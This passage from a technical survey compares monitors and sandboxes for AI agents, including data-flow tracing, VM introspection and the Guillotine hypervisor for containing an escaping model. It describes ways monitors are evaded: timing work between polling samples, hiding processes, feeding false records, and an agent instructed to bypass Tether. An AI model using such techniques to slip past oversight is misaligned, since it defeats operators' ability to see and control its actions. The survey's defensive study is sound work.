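Under Tether, `report.py` from the earlier example would appear to upload both the spreadsheet and the configuration file, because it reads both before it contacts the web server. If the operator had labelled the configuration file Secret, Tether's test policy would block the request unless the server counted as part of the local network. The same caution causes trouble with searches, because a command that looks for a word in every file also opens the secret ones, and Tether treats them as read by the agent.

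*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, runs the agent in a small virtual machine and observes the file operations and network requests that cross its boundary, but not the processes inside. It looks for sensitive values in what the agent sends, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. Matching values avoids treating unrelated output as a copy, but it misses data that a program has encoded. Tether would still connect the encoded data to its source, because the same process read the file.

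Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of the 24 rules used in their tests, including that Secret data can't leave the local network. The proofs start from the general actions, so they don't cover mistakes in translating system calls into them. The researchers looked for such mistakes with randomly generated file operations and with an agent instructed to get past the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether. This suggests that the researchers fixed real gaps, but the test had only ten tasks, so others may remain.

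### Results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues evaluated Tether by replaying recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering on systems with several services. The agent had an ordinary task in every run and also had a harmful side task in the adversarial runs. They used the same rules throughout but set the labels and permitted hosts from each ordinary task's description, without using information about the side tasks.

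They also tested Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands before they run. They ran it with Claude Sonnet 5, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked (of 199) | Benign runs blocked (of 218) | LinuxArena: attacks blocked (of 145) | Benign runs blocked (of 1,372) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
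| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether did much better on the first benchmark. On the second, Auto Mode with the policy missed two attacks but blocked about a third as many benign runs as Tether. The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can model. A language model may do better on the excluded attacks that depend on the meaning of a file's contents.

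Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on traces from these benchmarks and describe no held-out test runs. The policy blocked all 344 attacks, which would suggest a miss rate below about 1% if the runs had been new to it. The replay also couldn't show how an agent would react to a refusal, since the recorded commands stayed the same.

Of the 74 benign runs that Tether blocked, 50 changed protected files in ways the task hadn't requested, for example by installing a package. Another 7 contacted hosts missing from the task's list, and 17 read sensitive files. An operator may want some of these runs blocked. But if one run in 1,000 contained an attack, a false-positive rate of 4.7% would mean about 47 false alarms for each attack.

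### What "in scope" leaves out

Sistla and colleagues first removed runs that they couldn't replay from start to finish or that needed services they couldn't imitate. From the rest, they kept those in which every action ran in the foreground and had effects that Tether could capture and model. This excluded three kinds of activity:

- **Background processes.** Tether pauses any process that outlives its command and then resumes or ends it, depending on the policy. `strace` stops when the main command exits, so a resumed process runs without a trace.
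- **Databases.** A program sends a query to a database server, which is a separate process. The trace shows the connection, but Tether can't tell which rows the server read or changed.
- **Harm in permitted content.** An agent can put malicious code in a file that it has permission to edit. Its system calls look the same as those for an ordinary edit.

The paper gives percentages for the excluded activity but not the number of runs removed. It reports that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs require a judgement about content. A stricter policy that prohibits background processes and database access would catch another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively. It is unclear whether these are shares of all replayable runs or only of those outside the scope. Either way, the perfect score covers a selected part of the benchmarks. The stricter policy would also make many normal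 development tasks impossible, and Sistla and colleagues don't report how many benign runs it would block.

Tether also blocks io_uring, a Linux feature that lets a program place requests in memory shared with the kernel instead of making a separate system call for each. It does this because an ordinary trace of reads and writes would miss those requests. Programs that depend on io_uring therefore won't work.

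### The missing time for `strace`

Sistla and colleagues say that `strace` has significant overhead and slowed their experiments. They don't report how long Tether takes per command, or give separate times for the temporary layer, the proxy or the policy check.

The `ptrace` figure cited earlier from *The Endokernel*, about 20 microseconds per call, gives a rough estimate of the overhead. At that rate, tracing would add 40 seconds to the invented 90-second task, but only about 0.1 seconds to a command that makes 5,000 calls. The figure is not a measurement of `strace`, whose overhead could well be higher because it normally stops the program twice for each call, once for the arguments and once for the result, and also writes a line of text.

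Copying files adds a further delay that depends on their size. With ordinary OverlayFS, changing one line of a large file can require copying the whole file first. Some file systems avoid this by letting the original and the copy share unchanged blocks.

Overheads have been measured for KAIROS, but its design is different. It adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request. Hempel and colleagues call this negligible next to the time the model takes, but it would add about 19 seconds to 10,000 sequential file operations in the working directory. KAIROS doesn't intercept operations on the virtual machine's own system files, so installing a tool there avoids this delay.

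### Letting the command run ahead

`strace` stops the program at every call, but Tether doesn't need those stops to prevent file changes. The changes go to a temporary layer, and Tether decides what to do with them only after the command ends. An asynchronous tracer with less overhead could record the calls without stopping the command. Tether would then wait only once, at the end, to finish processing the records.

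Sistla and colleagues suggest an eBPF tracer as a replacement. In the invented task, tracepoints would cut the tracing delay from 40 seconds to about 0.3 seconds, plus the time to transfer and process the records. The tracer would have to report any lost records, because some eBPF tools dropped most of their records under heavy load. Tether could still find a changed file in the temporary layer if it lost the record of the write. But if it lost the record of a read, it would have no other evidence that the file's data might have reached the output, and could give the output too weak a label. If records were missing, the safe response would be to discard the changes and rerun the command with a slower tracer.

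The proxy can't hold a network request until the command ends if the program needs the reply to continue. But if the record of reading the inventory were still in a buffer when the upload reached the proxy, Tether might treat the upload as Public. The proxy would therefore have to hold each request until Tether had processed all the earlier records, and the command would pause for each request instead of for each system call.

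KAIROS can postpone some of these decisions too. When a request changes something on a server and the agent needs only a confirmation, KAIROS can hold the request and give the agent a provisional reply. A request that fetches a web page has to wait for a decision, because KAIROS can't provide the page without fetching it. If KAIROS later refuses the held request, it discards the file changes that followed and tells the agent what happened, but it can't remove the provisional reply from the model's conversation.

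Working from provisional results can confuse the agent. In Hempel and colleagues' tests on open-ended tasks, performance fell to 90% of its usual level when the agent had to continue past one held action, and to 62% when there were two or more. These tests used simulated tools connected to KAIROS, so they tested the decision method but not the virtual machine's boundary.

### Going back without a policy

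Other sandboxes let an agent return to an earlier state but don't examine what its commands did with the data. The transactional sandbox in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) copies the project directory before any command that might change it. It restores the copy if the command reports an error and otherwise keeps the changes. It also uses a list of forbidden commands to block the most obviously destructive ones before they run.

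Discarding a command's changes when it reports an error is useful when an installation fails halfway, but it doesn't protect against a harmful command that succeeds. It would also throw away any report written by a test program that found a bug, because test programs usually report an error when they find one. The forbidden list worked in all 20 of Yan's attempts, but Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub in which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

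Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, which doesn't match the times in the same paper. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39%. Most of the extra 1.82 seconds went into copying a 250 MB directory, so a larger project would take longer even if the command changed only one file.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox for agents that try several solutions and go back when one fails. The sandbox saves only the changes since the last saved state. It saves files by making the current upper layer read-only and adding an empty one on top. It saves a program's memory by creating a paused copy of the process, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes it. To go back, it selects the old file layers and starts a new process from the paused copy.

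After a rollback, a running program may still hold in memory file contents that no longer exist on disk, so DeltaBox restores the files and the memory together. Tether discards only file changes. This matters less for short commands, whose processes end anyway, than for a Python session that stays open throughout the task.

| System | What decides whether changes stay | What it can restore | Reported time |
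|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | A policy on data flow | Files changed by the command | None |
| Yan's sandbox | Whether the command reports an error | The project directory | 1.82 s added to a 4.69 s installation |
| DeltaBox | The agent's search program | Project files and process memory | 10.83 ms to save, 1.86 ms to go back |

DeltaBox's times are averages from replayed coding tasks. It saves a state while the agent waits for the model, so the 10.83 milliseconds this takes add no delay, although saving still uses processor time. On the same tasks, the agent sandbox E2B, which saves whole virtual machines, took 1,072 milliseconds to save a state and 425 to restore one. DeltaBox's paused copies also use memory, which, without a limit, grew to 4.7 times its original level within 28 saved states. DeltaBox can remove old copies and restore from disk instead, which takes 9.29 milliseconds.

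DeltaBox doesn't record which files a process read or judge whether an upload is safe, so the figures don't show that it could replace Tether with less overhead. It could restore the report after the agent copied the inventory over it, but it wouldn't stop the agent from uploading the report first.

### Effects outside the temporary layer

None of these systems can take back a request once it has left the machine. Tether allows or blocks requests while the command runs, but keeps or discards file changes only at the end. If a script makes a permitted upload and then tries to change a protected file, Tether can refuse the command and discard its file changes, but the upload has already happened.

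Some remote actions have an opposite. In Yan's example, an agent rents a cloud server and then fails a later check. The sandbox could then send the provider a request to shut the server down. The sandbox would need a reversing action for each service, and shutting the server down wouldn't refund the rent already paid. There is no such action for an email that someone has read or a secret that another company has received.

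Discarding a command's temporary layer also doesn't undo the rows it added to a database on the same machine, because the database server makes those changes in its own process, outside the layer. Dong and colleagues say that undoing changes in a remote database requires help from the service, such as keeping them in a transaction that it can still cancel. DeltaBox also leaves files outside the project directory as they are, and it doesn't save the state of the virtual machine's kernel.

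## Livewire, SIM and DRAKVUF: watching the memory of a virtual machine

Sandlock, AgentSight and Tether all rely on the kernel that runs the agent's programs, so their records are no longer reliable if an attacker takes over that kernel. A virtual machine gives the agent its own complete kernel, the guest kernel, while the monitor can stay outside on the host. But very little of what the programs inside are doing is normally visible from the host.

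### Small virtual machines for agents

Virtual machines used to take seconds to start, which is long for a sandbox that may run one short task. Firecracker, which Amazon released as open source in 2018, starts faster because it leaves out features its users don't need, such as old hardware devices, USB and graphics. It has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, an older program that does the same job for many kinds of guest. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a guest ran application code within 125 milliseconds, that each guest added less than 5 MB of memory, and that one host could create up to 150 guests a second. The news site LWN divides the starting time into about 12 milliseconds for the Firecracker process and another 125 for the guest to start its first program.

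These figures are at least six years old and come from a stripped-down guest kernel. The 5 MB excludes the guest's own memory. Sixty-four sandboxes would need at most 320 MB for Firecracker itself, plus memory for each guest's kernel and its own copies of cached files.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) names E2B and Vercel Sandbox among the hosted agent platforms that use Firecracker. The SideKernel tool runs on a Mac, where it starts a small Linux virtual machine for Claude Code and shares the developer's current directory with it. Prasakis assumes that the agent may turn hostile and have full privileges inside the virtual machine. The evaluation compares SideKernel with similar products on 23 features, which don't include speed or memory use.

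### What reaches the host

On a Firecracker host, KVM and one Firecracker process per guest together act as the hypervisor, which controls the guest's access to memory and devices. Running `ps` on the host lists one process for each virtual machine and none of the programs inside it.

The processor runs most of the guest's instructions directly. When Python makes a system call, the processor switches from user mode to kernel mode within the guest, and the guest kernel handles the call without involving the host. Only certain events, such as an access to a virtual device's controls, cause a VM exit, in which the processor saves the guest's state and switches to the hypervisor. The hypervisor then handles the event and resumes the guest.

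Memory addresses go through two translations. The guest's page tables turn a program's addresses into what the guest kernel treats as physical addresses. The second-stage page tables, which the hypervisor controls, turn those into real addresses on the host. Each second-stage entry also sets whether the guest may read, write or execute a page, typically 4 kilobytes of memory. An access that breaks these rules causes a VM exit, even if the guest's own tables allow it.

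Small virtual machines commonly access disks and networks through queues in memory that the guest shares with the host. To read from its disk, the guest kernel puts a request in the queue with a block number and the address of an empty buffer. It then notifies the host, which fills the buffer and sends an interrupt. One notification can cover several requests, so there are fewer exits than if the guest operated each part of a real disk controller.

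When `report.py` runs in such a guest, the host gets the following by default:

| What happens in the guest | What reaches the host |
|---|---|
| The shell starts Python | Nothing, or disk requests if the program isn't yet in the guest's memory |
| Python reads the spreadsheet from the virtual disk | Block numbers and their contents, unless the guest has them cached |
| Python reads the spreadsheet from a shared folder | Requests for a named file, though caching can hide repeated reads |
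| Python adds up the sales | Processor time |
| Python contacts the web server | Packets with an address and encrypted contents |

With a virtual disk, the host would have to interpret the guest's file system to find out which file a block belongs to. SideKernel shares its folder through VirtioFS, which passes file requests to the host, so a monitor on the host could tell the spreadsheet from the configuration file. Anything the monitor learned about the program making the request would come from the guest kernel. KAIROS, the boundary monitor from the previous section, has this kind of view.

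SideKernel doesn't yet log processes, files or outside addresses; Prasakis leaves that for future work. Of the five products tested, only Docker Sandboxes showed which domain names the guest had looked up.

SideKernel already has two components that could record more. A proxy on the host adds the user's credentials to the agent's requests to the model, so it could also save the conversation, including the commands in the model's replies. A small program inside the guest sets up the shared folder and forwards network ports. It could log processes, but under Prasakis's assumption the agent has enough privileges to stop it or feed it false information.

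### Livewire reads the guest from outside

Introspection recovers the missing detail by reading a virtual machine's memory and processor state from outside its operating system. Garfinkel and Rosenblum set out the approach in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), with a prototype called Livewire. They wanted a monitor that had nearly as much information as one inside the machine but was out of an intruder's reach.

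Livewire used a modified version of VMware Workstation that presented the guest's entire memory to the monitor as a file. To interpret this file, Garfinkel and Rosenblum adapted `crash`, a tool for examining the memory of a Linux machine that has failed. Most of the tool still worked because a running guest's memory has the same structures. Six short Python programs then checked the results against security rules, four of them periodically and two in response to particular events.

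One periodic check retrieved the guest's list of processes through a remote shell and compared it with the list in memory. If a process appeared only in memory, something was hiding it. This worked well against rootkits, tools that conceal an intruder's presence, because all the rootkits tested could hide processes. An operator could use the same comparison on an agent that has administrator rights in its sandbox and may have replaced the tools that report on it.

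### From bytes to a process list

Linux keeps a record of each process in memory and links the records into a ring. Suppose that, in one particular kernel, the link is 900 bytes from the start of a record, the process number is at 1,200 and the name is at 1,800 (invented positions). The monitor rebuilds the list as follows:

1. It looks up the address of the first process's record in the kernel's symbol table, a list of names and addresses produced when someone builds the kernel.
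2. That address makes sense only to the guest kernel, so the monitor follows the guest's page tables to find the corresponding bytes.
3. It reads the process number at position 1,200 and the name at position 1,800.
4. It reads the link at position 900. The link leads to the same position in the next record, so the monitor subtracts 900 to find where that record starts.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it returns to the first record.

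The result would include the shell and Python. From Python's record, the monitor can follow links to the table of open files, and from there to the names of the spreadsheet and the configuration file. It recovers the objects that a system-call monitor would report, but only as they exist at a single moment, without the calls that produced that state.

The positions change with the kernel's version and build options. Livewire took them from the guest kernel's debugging information, which describes every type of record. With the wrong description, the monitor may read nonsense or, worse, wrong values that look plausible. Many current kernels also load at a random address each time they start, so the monitor has to find that address first.

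This is easier in an agent's sandbox than on a machine whose owner chooses and updates the kernel. SideKernel always starts the same precompiled kernel and pins it by its hash, a short value that changes if the file does. Someone with the debugging information for that build could prepare a single description that works for every sandbox. The agent's own programs are harder to describe, because an agent may install another version of Python during the task. The monitor would then need a new description to find the spreadsheet's rows in the process's memory.

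### When the layout is unknown or false

A monitor can run some checks without knowing the kernel's layout. Livewire searched all of the guest's memory for byte sequences from known attack tools. It sometimes found a tool before anyone had run it, because the file was already in the guest's disk cache or in the memory of the program downloading it. The search also caused false alarms. The string "adore", the name of a rootkit, is specific enough for checking selected files but too common for searching all of memory.

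A monitor can also use the processor's registers. One register points to the page tables in use, and the kernel changes it when it switches between processes with separate memory. The monitor can therefore tell such processes apart without reading kernel records, but this doesn't reveal their names or purposes. *Reliability and Security Monitoring of Virtual Machines Using Hardware Architectural Invariants* (Pham, Estrada and colleagues, 2014) presents HyperTap, which builds on properties of the hardware. HyperTap also collects events once in the hypervisor and lets several monitors use the same log, so they don't each have to intercept the guest.

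Knowing the layout doesn't help if an attacker has changed how the kernel uses it. An intruder who controls the guest kernel can remove a process from the ring of records while other parts of the kernel continue to run it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum describe a similar trick with the system-call table, which tells the kernel where to find the code for each call. The attacker leaves the original table alone and directs the kernel to a modified copy, so a monitor that checks the original detects no change.

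Livewire blocked some of these changes by write-protecting the kernel's code and important tables from outside the virtual machine. Garfinkel and Rosenblum acknowledge that many sensitive records remained unprotected. The kernel has to change most of them during normal work, so the monitor can't forbid all writes to them.

An intruder can also use false records to attack the monitor. They could turn part of the ring into a loop that never returns to the first record, and a naive monitor would follow it forever. Incorrect lengths could trigger memory errors in a tool like `crash`, which is written in C and assumes the kernel's data is correct. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore ran this part of the monitor in a separate process, which Livewire could stop and restart, and recommended treating everything from the guest as potentially hostile.

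### Polling and the chance of missing a process

The simplest schedule is polling, in which the monitor reads the guest's memory at regular intervals. If the guest keeps running during a read, a record may change halfway through, and the monitor could, for example, combine an old link with a new process number. Pausing the guest prevents this but adds a delay, and the kernel may be partway through updating its list when the pause comes. Garfinkel and Rosenblum left the handling of such half-finished changes as an open problem.

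Polling can also miss short processes altogether. Suppose the monitor takes an instantaneous sample every T seconds and a process lives for d seconds, starting at a random point between two samples. The wait until the next sample is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T seconds. The monitor catches the process if that wait is no longer than d, so

probability of catching it = min(1, d/T).

A monitor that samples memory once a second has a 5% chance of catching a process that lives for 50 milliseconds. If an agent starts 20 such processes at independent times, the monitor will catch one on average and has a 36% chance of catching none. To be certain of catching them all, it must sample at least every 50 milliseconds.

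Reading or pausing a guest can affect its timing, so a hostile program may be able to work out the schedule and start its work just after a sample. An operator can prevent this by making the gaps between samples random. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution with mean T, the next sample is equally likely at every moment, and the probability of detection becomes 1 − e^(−d/T). The 50-millisecond process still has a 4.9% chance of detection, but a process that lives for one second has only a 63% chance, whereas regular sampling would always catch it.

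Here, d is how long the evidence lasts, which can be longer than the process runs. A script that finishes in 50 milliseconds may stay in the guest's disk cache for minutes, where a memory search could still find it. Its entry in the process list and its network connection may be gone by then.

The monitor can also inspect the guest while the agent waits for the model. The sandbox is often idle then, so the monitor can pause the guest and read its memory in a stable state without delaying the task. This would reveal programs that a command left running in the background, but it would miss processes that started and finished within the command, including `report.py`.

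Polling takes processor time even when nothing happens. Garfinkel and Rosenblum measured the slowdown it caused while a guest with 256 MB of memory copied the Linux source code from one directory to another. The slowdown generally fell as they lengthened the interval between polls, but the results were erratic at short intervals. Searching all of memory also takes longer on a guest with more memory, while the time to read a process list depends on the number of processes.

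### Trapping and the size of a page

The alternative is to trap the event, which stops the guest so that the monitor can inspect its memory at that moment. To catch new processes, the monitor can put a breakpoint in the guest kernel's function for creating them. Each call to the function then causes a VM exit, and the monitor reads the arguments while the guest is paused. This catches the 50-millisecond process as reliably as one that runs for an hour, provided that the guest uses the function in the expected way.

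The monitor can also use memory permissions to trap writes. Livewire marked the kernel's code and system-call table as read-only for the guest. When an attack tool tried to change them, the hypervisor stopped the guest before the write took effect. This blocked all the kernel backdoors in the test. The guest resumed only on an instruction from the monitor, so a crash in Livewire's rules would have left the guest stopped.

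These traps produced no measurable slowdown when a guest unpacked the Linux source code, because nothing triggered them. Garfinkel and Rosenblum had limited them to changes that should never happen in normal use. Protecting data that change often could slow the guest, because every write would trigger a trap. Permissions apply to whole pages, so writes to other data on the same page would trigger it too.

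To watch one 8-byte field on a 4,096-byte page, a monitor has to block writes to the entire page, so a write to any of the other 4,088 bytes also stops the guest. If writes were spread evenly over the page in 8-byte steps, 511 of every 512 traps would be irrelevant. For each of them, the hypervisor has to find out what the guest was writing, allow that one write and protect the page again. At 10,000 writes a second and 10 microseconds per trap (both figures are invented), the guest would be stopped for a tenth of the time, even if the field never changed.

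A breakpoint in the function that creates processes causes far fewer stops than a watch on the process list, because process records change whenever a process runs and often share pages with other kernel data.

Trapping every system call would require an exit even for calls that the guest otherwise handles without the host. Garfinkel and Rosenblum expected this to add a lot of overhead and suggested running small, safe filters inside the hypervisor to pass only relevant events to the monitor. eBPF programs later did much the same in the Linux kernel. For events that the guest can report without waiting for a response, the hypervisor can also pause the whole guest when the monitor falls behind. This slows the agent, as `auditd` did in the tests of lost records, but doesn't lose events.

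### SIM puts the monitor back inside

Switching to a monitor outside the guest takes time because the processor has to leave the guest and later return. *Secure In-VM Monitoring Using Hardware Virtualization* (Sharif, Lee and colleagues, 2009) shows how to avoid most of these exits. Its system, SIM, places the monitor inside the guest but in memory that the guest kernel can't reach.

SIM gives the monitor its own page tables, which the hypervisor maintains. Through these tables, the monitor can read and write the guest kernel's memory but can't execute any code there. The tables that the guest uses don't include the monitor's memory at all. When the guest reaches an event of interest, control passes to the monitor in these steps:

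1. A hook in the guest kernel jumps to an entry gate, a short piece of code that the hypervisor has write-protected.
2. The gate turns off interrupts, saves the registers and switches to the monitor's page tables.
3. It switches to a stack in the monitor's own memory, so that the guest can't choose where the monitor writes.
4. The monitor consults the processor's record of recent jumps to confirm that the call came from the right hook.
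5. It evaluates the event and returns through an exit gate, which restores the guest's page tables.

Switching page tables normally caused a VM exit in this kind of virtual machine. Intel's processors let the guest switch without an exit to tables on a short approved list, which held up to four on the models Sharif and colleagues used, and SIM added its own to the list. The hypervisor still intervened when the guest tried to map or change protected memory.

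The prototype ran Windows XP on KVM with a four-core Intel processor. Sharif and colleagues compared it with a monitor they had also built, which ran in a second virtual machine.

| Measurement | Monitor in a second virtual machine | SIM |
|---|---|---|
| Reach an empty monitor and return | 5.055 µs | 0.469 µs |
| Check a new process | 28.039 µs | 3.967 µs |
| Trace system calls, average slowdown | 46.10% | 4.15% |
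| Trace system calls during text editing | 128.84% | 9.64% |
| Trace system calls during file decryption | 2.53% | 0.45% |

An unprotected monitor inside the guest took 3.487 microseconds to check a new process. SIM's protection added about 14% to that time, while moving the monitor to a second virtual machine added about 700%. (Sharif and colleagues report 690.5%, but their times give an increase of 704%.) The last three rows of the table come from PCMark 05, a set of everyday desktop tasks. These rows differ mainly because some tasks make system calls more often than others.

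In the invented 90-second task with 2 million system calls, reaching the outside monitor for each call would add about 10 seconds, or 11%, while SIM would add about 0.9 seconds, or 1%. Evaluating the calls would take additional time with either monitor. Checking only new processes would take the outside monitor much less time, 0.14 seconds if the task started 5,000 of them. Polling every 50 milliseconds would require 1,800 samples. If each took 1 millisecond, also an invented figure, they would use 1.8 seconds of processor time, although possibly on a core that the agent doesn't need.

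Outside monitoring can be faster than the comparison suggests. Sharif and colleagues' outside monitor had to request access to the guest's memory from the hypervisor each time it checked a process, and they found that these requests accounted for the time beyond the basic switch. Livewire had the guest's whole memory available as a file from the start. A monitor set up that way would still incur the delay of the exit, but it wouldn't need a separate request to read each page.

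Moving the monitor inside the guest doesn't close the semantic gap. SIM's monitor can't call the guest kernel's functions, because the guest may have altered them, so it has to follow the kernel's records as Livewire does. The prototype also couldn't read memory that the guest had moved to disk. When it tried, it skipped the instruction as if the read had succeeded, which could leave the monitor with incorrect data.

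The system-call test by Sharif and colleagues also did less work than real monitoring would. The tracer recorded each call's number and a fixed number of raw arguments, and sent the results out of the guest once every 10,000 calls. It didn't follow pointers to find file names or check whether a call was safe. Sharif and colleagues expected SIM's advantage over the outside monitor to grow with more detailed inspection, because the outside monitor would have to request guest memory more often, but they didn't test this.

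SIM's design also depends on page tables that the hypervisor builds and updates for the guest. Later processors can use second-stage tables in hardware, which lets the guest change its own page tables without exiting to the hypervisor. That removes the delay SIM was avoiding, but a new version of SIM would have to protect the monitor through the second-stage tables.

### DRAKVUF hides its breakpoints

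DRAKVUF uses the Xen hypervisor to monitor the guest from outside, tracing it through breakpoints without installing special software in it. *Scalability, Fidelity and Stealth in the DRAKVUF Dynamic Malware Analysis System*, from 2014, presents it as a way to study malware that might behave differently if it detected a monitor.

A breakpoint changes the guest's code, so a program that reads the code could discover the breakpoint. According to the Xen Project, DRAKVUF prevents this by using the second-stage tables to make the page containing the one-byte breakpoint instruction execute-only. The guest can still run the code, but any attempt to read it causes an exit. DRAKVUF then restores the original byte and lets the guest execute only the instruction that does the reading, so the program sees the original code. Afterwards, DRAKVUF puts the breakpoint back and makes the page execute-only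 again.

This protection also covers a whole page, so the guest stops even when a program reads a part of the page unrelated to the breakpoint, such as constant data, which sometimes shares a page with code.

When the guest reaches the breakpoint, DRAKVUF can read the registers and memory to find out what the program is trying to do. The guest must then execute the original instruction. The monitor can restore it for one step, but if the guest has several virtual processors, another one might run the same code during that step without being stopped. Xen can prevent this by keeping two sets of second-stage tables, one leading to the page with the breakpoint and one to an unchanged copy. The stopped processor uses the unchanged copy for one instruction, while the others keep using the page with the breakpoint.

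Such a step usually needs two exits, one at the breakpoint and one after the original instruction. Sharif and colleagues measured 5 microseconds for reaching an outside monitor and returning. If each exit took that long, a breakpoint would add about 10 microseconds, and breakpoints on all 2 million system calls in the invented task would add 20 seconds, or 22%. This estimate is rough because their figure comes from different hardware and a different hypervisor. An emulator can avoid the second exit by carrying out the original instruction in software.

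DRAKVUF can place breakpoints on functions deep inside the guest kernel as well as on system calls. This matters for kernel rootkits, which can call kernel functions directly without making a system call. DRAKVUF also detects file accesses by following the kernel's memory allocations. When the kernel reserves memory for a record of an open file, DRAKVUF saves the address and can later read the file's name from the record.

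### Using introspection on an agent's sandbox

A breakpoint in Python's encryption library could give a host monitor the plain text of `report.py`'s web request, much as AgentSight's probes do from within the same kernel. The monitor would have to wait until the guest had loaded that part of the library, since Linux reads many pages from disk only when a program first uses them. If several processes shared the page, the breakpoint would stop any of them that reached it, so the monitor would have to identify the right process from the page-table register or the kernel's records.

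Livewire's design lets an operator save a guest's whole memory when an alarm occurs. The saved memory is valuable evidence, but it also contains every secret the guest held at that moment, including the access key.

Polling is easier to add to a KVM-based sandbox than trapping. The guest's memory is part of the memory of the host process that runs it, so another host program with the necessary rights can read it. Trapping requires hypervisor support. KVM had no introspection interface in 2009, so Sharif and colleagues had to write a limited one for their comparison. DRAKVUF uses features of Xen, so an operator can't simply attach it to Firecracker, which runs on KVM.

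There is little evidence of such monitoring in agent products. SideKernel has no observability out of the box, and none of Prasakis's 23 tests checks whether the host can list the guest's processes. Users may well want more observability. In Prasakis's survey before building SideKernel, many comments from current and former sandbox users called it important, though the survey was informal and included only 33 such users.

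Security also depends on the hypervisor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum assumed that a hypervisor would be hard to break into because it could be small and simple, and cited two research systems with about 30,000 lines of code each. Firecracker is not much larger, but it also relies on KVM, which adds 120,000 lines, and on the rest of the host's Linux kernel for scheduling, memory management and other tasks. Agache and colleagues accept this larger trusted base in return for components that have had years of testing. A flaw in any of these components could expose the monitor as well as the host.

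Guillotine reduces this dependence by giving the monitor its own processor cores. Confidential virtual machines, which Airlock uses, prevent the host from reading the guest's memory.

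## Guillotine: a monitor on its own processor cores

The sandboxes described so far confine the programs that an agent starts. The model usually runs elsewhere, often on another company's servers. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for those servers. It is meant to contain a future model that studies its hypervisor to find a way out, so the model and the hypervisor would run on separate sets of processor cores.

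Guillotine exists only as a design. Mickens and colleagues report no performance measurements, though they accept that it would make a model more expensive to run. The best evidence on its likely overhead comes from older systems that monitored a computer from separate hardware, and from companies that monitor the internal state of their own models.

### Separate cores and separate memory

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and its guests take turns on the same cores. A guest can't read the hypervisor's memory, but both leave traces in the core's caches and in its branch predictor, a circuit that predicts which instructions will come next. By timing its own operations, a guest may be able to infer what the hypervisor has been doing. Guillotine prevents this by giving the model's cores their own caches and memory, with no wires to the hypervisor's memory.

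Private connections run in the other direction. Through them, a hypervisor core can:

- pause a model core, read or change its registers, and then resume it or run it one instruction at a time;
- read and write the memory of a paused model core;
- set watchpoints on chosen instructions or memory locations;
- clear the core's caches and other internal state, where a model might hide data;
- switch the core off.

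The hypervisor also restricts the model core's page tables so that the model can't add machine code or change the code already there. This should stop a model from rewriting the software that runs it. It would also stop programs that generate machine code as they run, such as many JavaScript engines. The model could still run new programs written as Python scripts, because the processor treats a script as data for an interpreter that is already in memory.

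### Why ordinary instructions don't trap

The classic way to run a virtual machine is trap-and-emulate. The guest kernel runs without full privileges, and most of its instructions run directly on the processor. A sensitive instruction, which would read or change the state of the whole machine, causes a trap to the hypervisor. The hypervisor emulates the instruction using only the virtual machine's state, then resumes the guest. For example, if a guest kernel tries to turn off interrupts, the hypervisor stops delivering them to that guest but leaves them on for the rest of the machine.

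Guillotine doesn't trap sensitive instructions, because a model core has none. The model has the core to itself, so its software can handle the core's timer and errors without affecting anyone else. None of its instructions can reach the hypervisor's cores or memory, or operate a device directly. The core doesn't need second-stage page tables either, because no wires connect it to the hypervisor's memory. Ordinary computation therefore runs without VM exits, which also means that it gives the hypervisor no record of what the model is doing.

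Devices are different. Suppose the model has produced the command `python report.py` and its server has to send this reply to the agent program:

1. The server's software, running on a model core, writes the reply into a region of memory that both kinds of core can reach.
2. It writes to the address of its network port, the channel that the hypervisor has granted it for that device. This interrupts a hypervisor core.
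3. The hypervisor core examines the request and can consult a misbehaviour detector, whose design Mickens and colleagues leave open.
4. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor core operates the network card itself.
5. It writes the result into the shared memory and interrupts the model core.

The monitor receives the whole request before it takes effect and can refuse or change it. The hypervisor also sets up the encrypted connection, so it can read the reply before encryption. But like the tool-call log, the reply doesn't show which files `report.py` will open.

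This check is synchronous, although the model core can do other work while it waits. Cloud servers commonly avoid such waits with SR-IOV, a technique that makes one device appear as several and lets each guest use its share directly. Guillotine forbids SR-IOV because it would prevent the hypervisor from checking every request. Mickens and colleagues don't estimate how much this slows the system. If a server made 100,000 requests a second and each took 5 microseconds to check (both figures are invented), the checks would occupy half of one hypervisor core. A detector that used a language model would take far longer per request.

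When the detector raises an alarm, Guillotine can restrict the model's ports, or close them all while leaving the cores on for examination. More drastic responses are to disconnect the power and network cables, damage the cables so that someone has to replace them, or destroy the hardware. Any three of the seven administrators can tighten the restrictions, but relaxing them takes five. The system also goes offline if the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, so a model can't escape the restrictions by cutting that connection. An ordinary fault in the connection would also interrupt the service.

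### Reading memory from a stopped core

Mickens and colleagues want "a pervasive ability to inspect all aspects of a model's computational state". Their hypervisor can reach every register and memory location of a model core, but only while the core is stopped. If it stops the core f times a second for p seconds each time, then

share of the core's time lost = f × p.

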